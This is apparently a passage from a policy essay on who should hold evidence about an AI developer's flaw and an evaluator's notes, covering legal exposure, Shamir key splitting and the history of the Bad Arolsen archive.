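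Larkfield deposits copies of the logs and the flaw and keeps the originals. The evaluator deposits her notes and keeps nothing. Five bodies could be the holder:

- A private foundation in Geneva, which runs its own servers and has no immunity.
- A treaty body in Geneva, with a headquarters agreement and a board of fifteen governments. The United States isn't a member.
- A data embassy in Luxembourg, on servers that belong to Norway.
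- The EU AI Office in Brussels. The evaluator sends her notes through its whistleblower channel.
- A body in Vienna that only inspects on site. It has immunity in Austria, sends the evaluator as its own inspector, and holds her notes and its findings but nothing of Larkfield's.

| Holder | US subpoena | Host-state warrant | US sanctions | Theft | Request from a member state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
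| Geneva foundation | No direct force, but in a criminal case Swiss officials can collect the file for the Americans | Police take everything | Banks and insurers may leave; American developers stop depositing | Everything | It has no member states; its statutes decide who may read |
| Treaty body | No direct force, and Swiss officials can't collect the file | Police need the body's consent | The same, plus pressure on the fifteen governments | Everything | Depends on the treaty; possibly the whole file |
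| Data embassy | Washington has to ask Norway | Luxembourg's police must stay out; a Norwegian warrant works | Unlikely against Norway, though suppliers may leave | Everything | It has no board; Norway reads what its own law allows |
| EU AI Office | No direct force; the EU may share the file under an agreement | Belgian police need consent or an order from the EU's court | Unlikely against the EU; Washington can stop Larkfield from sending more | Whatever the Office hasn't yet deleted | National regulators may get what they need to apply the AI Act |
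| Inspection-only body | Larkfield produces the originals; the notes stay in Vienna | American police can take the originals in California; Austrian police can't take the notes | Inspectors can't enter the United States | Notes and findings | Findings, and the notes if the treaty allows |

No court has ruled on a body like these, so the entries are inferences from existing law and from what has happened to comparable bodies.

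### The copy that stays in California

An American prosecutor would serve her subpoena on Larkfield, which has the logs and the description of the flaw in its own building. The protection that most of the custodians appear to have in the subpoena column would therefore hardly hinder her. Because a developer keeps its own copy, its government does not need to go to the custodian. Custody mainly protects information that the developer does not hold or might destroy.

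The evaluator's notes gain the most protection because Larkfield doesn't hold them. The prosecutor can still question the engineer about what she told the evaluator, and can subpoena the evaluator the next time they land in San Francisco. A treaty that protects the notes therefore has to protect the evaluator too, and the United States would have to join it.

Depositing the logs helps only if Larkfield loses its own copy. It might delete the logs after ninety days under its ordinary storage policy, or go bankrupt and leave nobody paying for the servers. The custodian would then have the only copy, and its immunity, which made little difference before, would determine whether anyone could see the evidence, including the injured hospital supplier, which may have the best claim to it. Absolute immunity would also help a developer that wiped its own records. The treaty should probably let a court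 obtain a deposited log once the developer's copy is gone.

Larkfield can't exploit this by sending its only copy to Geneva. American law punishes people who destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that hasn't started. Larkfield's engineers would also need the logs to find out what went wrong.

A second copy of the flaw's description only creates a second place to steal it from. Until the repair is released, Larkfield should deposit just a cryptographic fingerprint of the description, to prove what it knew and when.

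### The other odd entries

An engineer worried about American prosecutors would gain little from the data embassy, since Norway is an American ally and can answer a request for legal assistance.

The inspection-only body holds the least information that could be stolen, but the US government can disable it most easily, by refusing visas to its inspectors. The inspectors would then have only their notes, while the other four bodies would still have their files.

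Theft hardly varies with legal form, though the AI Office's duty to delete old files helps a little.

The treaty body has the strongest protection against outsiders, but its weak point is its own board, whose members can have full access to the records. For example, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement on the International Tracing Service* (2013) sets out terms that eleven governments concluded in 2011 for the archive at Bad Arolsen in Germany, which holds records on the victims of Nazi persecution. German courts and police may not seize the documents. In the other member countries, the documents are inviolable only as far as national law permits. Staff may testify in court only if the governing commission agrees. But every member government's representative has free access to everything in the archive, and every member government can have a complete copy.

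Those terms make sense for records that historians want to read. But they would let fifteen governments read about Larkfield's flaw without a warrant during the six weeks before the repair, and each could keep a copy of the evaluator's notes in a national archive under the jurisdiction of its own courts. An AI treaty that borrowed Bad Arolsen's inviolability clauses would have to leave out the clauses on members' access.

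### Splitting the key

Encryption can enforce some of the protections a treaty promises. If the custodian encrypts the file and divides the key among several countries, police who seize the servers cannot read it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a key so that a chosen number of shares can rebuild it, while fewer reveal nothing about it.

Here is the method for five shares, any three of which are enough.

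1. Take the key as a number. A real one is enormous, but let it be 7.
2. Hide it in a formula with two random numbers, say 3 and 2, to get 7 + 3x + 2x².
3. Work out the formula for x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The results are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Give one to each country, with its value of x.
4. To open the file, three countries combine their results. Only one curve of this type passes through three given points, and its value at x = 0 is the key. For the first three countries, the sum is 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7.

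Two countries can't work out the key, because for every possible key, some curve passes through their two points. Real systems keep only the remainders after division by a large prime, so even the size of a share gives no hint of the key.

Suppose the treaty body gives one share each to Switzerland, Brazil, Kenya, Singapore and Canada, and any three shares open the file. If Swiss police break the headquarters agreement and seize the servers and the Swiss share, they still need two more shares from countries where they have no power. If a fire destroys the share in Nairobi and an official in Ottawa loses another, the remaining three still open the file. Even if a thief then copies two of those three, the custodian can read the file and the thief cannot.

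Seizing a share is worse than copying it, because the custodian loses the share. If governments seized two of the five shares, the custodian could still open the file with the other three. If they seized a third, they could open the file and the custodian would lose access.

The scheme fails if close allies hold three of the five shares, as they would if Britain and Australia replaced Brazil and Kenya. The allies could order their own shareholders to hand over the shares, and then read every file without asking Switzerland or Singapore. They could also lock the archive by refusing to take part, because the other two shares aren't enough to open it.

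If a scheme has n shares and needs k of them to recover the file, it can tolerate k − 1 leaked shares and n − k lost ones. These two numbers always add up to n − 1, so adding shares helps, but with a fixed number of shares, tolerating one more leak means tolerating one fewer loss.

| Shares needed | Losses it survives | Thefts it survives | Allied seats that can read everything | Allied seats that can block everyone |
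|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 of 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A custodian that worries mostly about spies will be tempted to require every share of the key. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the professional body for academic cryptographers, did this for its 2025 election, in which three trustees each held a share. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* recounts that one trustee lost his, and the association had to annul the election. It then switched to requiring two of the three shares and promised clearer written procedures for the people who hold them, Turner reports. The association could rerun its election, but a custodian locked out of its only copy of an engineer's statement could not get another if she had died or was no longer willing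 to talk.

The location of the machines also matters. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the people who look after the key that secures the top level of the internet's address system, including a recovery-share holder from Trinidad and Tobago and backup representatives from Morocco, Taiwan and the Netherlands. But the devices that use the key are in two buildings in the United States. Choosing people from many countries guards against a dishonest insider, but does much less to guard against the government of the country where the equipment is kept.

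Two of Shamir's refinements would suit a custodian. The custodian can issue new shares of the same key at any time by choosing a new curve that gives the same value at x = 0. If it does this between 2027 and 2029 and all the holders destroy their old shares, a share that police seized in 2027 can't be combined with one they seize in 2029. The custodian can also give some holders more than one share. Suppose five countries had one share each, the treaty's judge had two, and any three shares could open the file. The judge and one country could then release a log that proved an accused person innocent, but anyone who stole the judge's shares would need only one more.

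These safeguards don't protect the file while somebody is reading it. To decrypt a document, the custodian has to rebuild the key on some machine, and an intruder on that machine sees what the reader sees. The hackers who broke into the ICRC's servers got past its encryption by posing as legitimate users.

### An archive that locked up too well

A custodian can also fail by preserving records but withholding them from the people who need them. The archive in Bad Arolsen, Germany, did this for decades. After the Second World War, the Allies gathered millions of Nazi and post-war documents there to trace missing people. The documents concern about 17.5 million people and include camp registers, transport lists and interviews with survivors.

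In 1955 governments put the archive, called the International Tracing Service, under an international commission that eventually had eleven member states. Germany paid for the archive and the ICRC ran it. Dreyfus (2013), in *Opening the Nazi archives at Bad Arolsen*, explains that the ICRC was there to guarantee impartiality, and that the Allies didn't want to trust Germany with the files only ten years after the war. Many people want a similar custodian for AI, with a neutral manager, several governments on the board, and a host that pays but doesn't control it.

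The archive was fairly open at first. According to Dreyfus, the service answered 205 inquiries about historical research in 1953 and 5,325 in 1976. Access narrowed after a change of director in the late 1970s, and under Charles-Claude Biedermann, who took over in 1985, visitors could see only the index of names. Accounts differ on how open the archive had been before 2007. The Congressional Research Service's *Opening of the International Tracing Service's Holocaust-Era Archives in Bad Arolsen, Germany* (2007) describes the direct access of 2007 as the first since the archive's creation, while the Arolsen Archives' *Ten Years after the Archives' Opening* calls it a reopening after nearly 25 years. Dreyfus's figures fit the second account better. If that account is right, the archive closed because a director interpreted the unchanged treaty more narrowly than his predecessors had.

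The ICRC had respectable reasons to resist opening the archive. It cited the privacy of the people in the files. According to the Arolsen Archives, it also feared that German companies and authorities would stop supplying documents if anyone could read them. Supporters of an AI custodian argue that developers would do the same. Privacy turned out to be a weak reason in this case, because many of the people it was meant to protect wanted the archive open.

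Once the archive was closed, it was hard to reopen. The commission tried to have Biedermann dismissed in 1992 and failed. By 1998 it had accepted opening the archive as an aim, but the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Opening Up of the Bad Arolsen Holocaust Archives in Germany* (2007), the record of a US congressional hearing, shows that the commission's members then disagreed about what the 1955 treaty allowed. The United States thought the commission could order the archive to open, while other governments and the director thought all eleven states had to amend the treaty first. Belgian and Israeli officials had copied records from the archive in the 1950s and 1960s, which was evidence for the American reading. Dreyfus writes that nobody knew which authority had the power to decide. Meanwhile the service had fallen far behind with its original job, with 425,000 requests unanswered by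 2006.

In May 2006 the governments agreed to amend the treaty. The amendment would let each member have a digital copy, which it would make available under its own privacy law. All eleven members had to ratify it, which took another eighteen months. In May 2007 the commission voted to send out copies before the last ratifications arrived, according to the World Jewish Congress (2007), and the first went to Washington and Jerusalem that August. Greece ratified last, on 26 November 2007, which Verdragenbank's *Protocol on the amendment of the Agreement constituting an International Commission* lists as the date the amendment entered into force. The archive opened two days later.

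An American diplomat told Congress that about 10 per cent of Holocaust survivors were dying each year. At that rate, roughly 15 per cent of the survivors alive when the governments reached their agreement had died before the last government ratified it. Miki Schwartz, one of the first survivors to see the files, learned in 2006 that the Nazis had listed him for a transport to Dora, a labour camp few prisoners survived, and then crossed his name out. Another record suggested he had been in the infirmary that day.

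### Rules for letting a file out

The 2011 agreement partly relaxed the unanimity rule for the governments that oversee the Bad Arolsen archive. Their commission still seeks consensus, but it can decide by simple majority if that fails. At least eight of the eleven members must be present, so five votes can be enough. Rules on using the archive for research still need unanimity, so any government can block a decision on the issue that caused the earlier trouble.

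An AI custodian's treaty should therefore name the person or board that can release a file, rather than leave the decision to the director's reading of a phrase like "for humanitarian purposes". It should also set release dates. Bad Arolsen stayed closed because one government could hold up the decision to open it. Larkfield's logs could instead become available to researchers after, say, five years, unless a majority of the board voted to keep them closed. That vote should not have to be unanimous, because a single hostile government could then force the release of a file that showed how to attack a power grid.

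Depositors' conditions need an end date as well. Under the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement on the Legal Status of the International Tracing Service* (2011), which contains the 2006 amendments, if a donor gave documents on the written understanding that only the tracing service would use them, nobody else may use them without the consent of the donor or its legal successor. The same clause would let a company that bought Larkfield out of bankruptcy keep Larkfield's logs closed indefinitely.

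The holders of the key shares can block a release under any of these rules by withholding their shares. If three of the five countries do so, the file stays encrypted even when the treaty requires its release. The treaty could require them to give their shares to its judge on the release date, but she could not force them to comply.

The Nazi records were decades old and described crimes that almost everyone wanted documented, so opening them endangered few people. An AI archive would differ in an important way, because it would hold some files that should stay closed for years and others that would be safe to open within weeks. Larkfield's flaw could be made public soon after most users have the repair. The engineer's statement should stay closed until she consents or dies, unless the judge finds that an accused person needs it.
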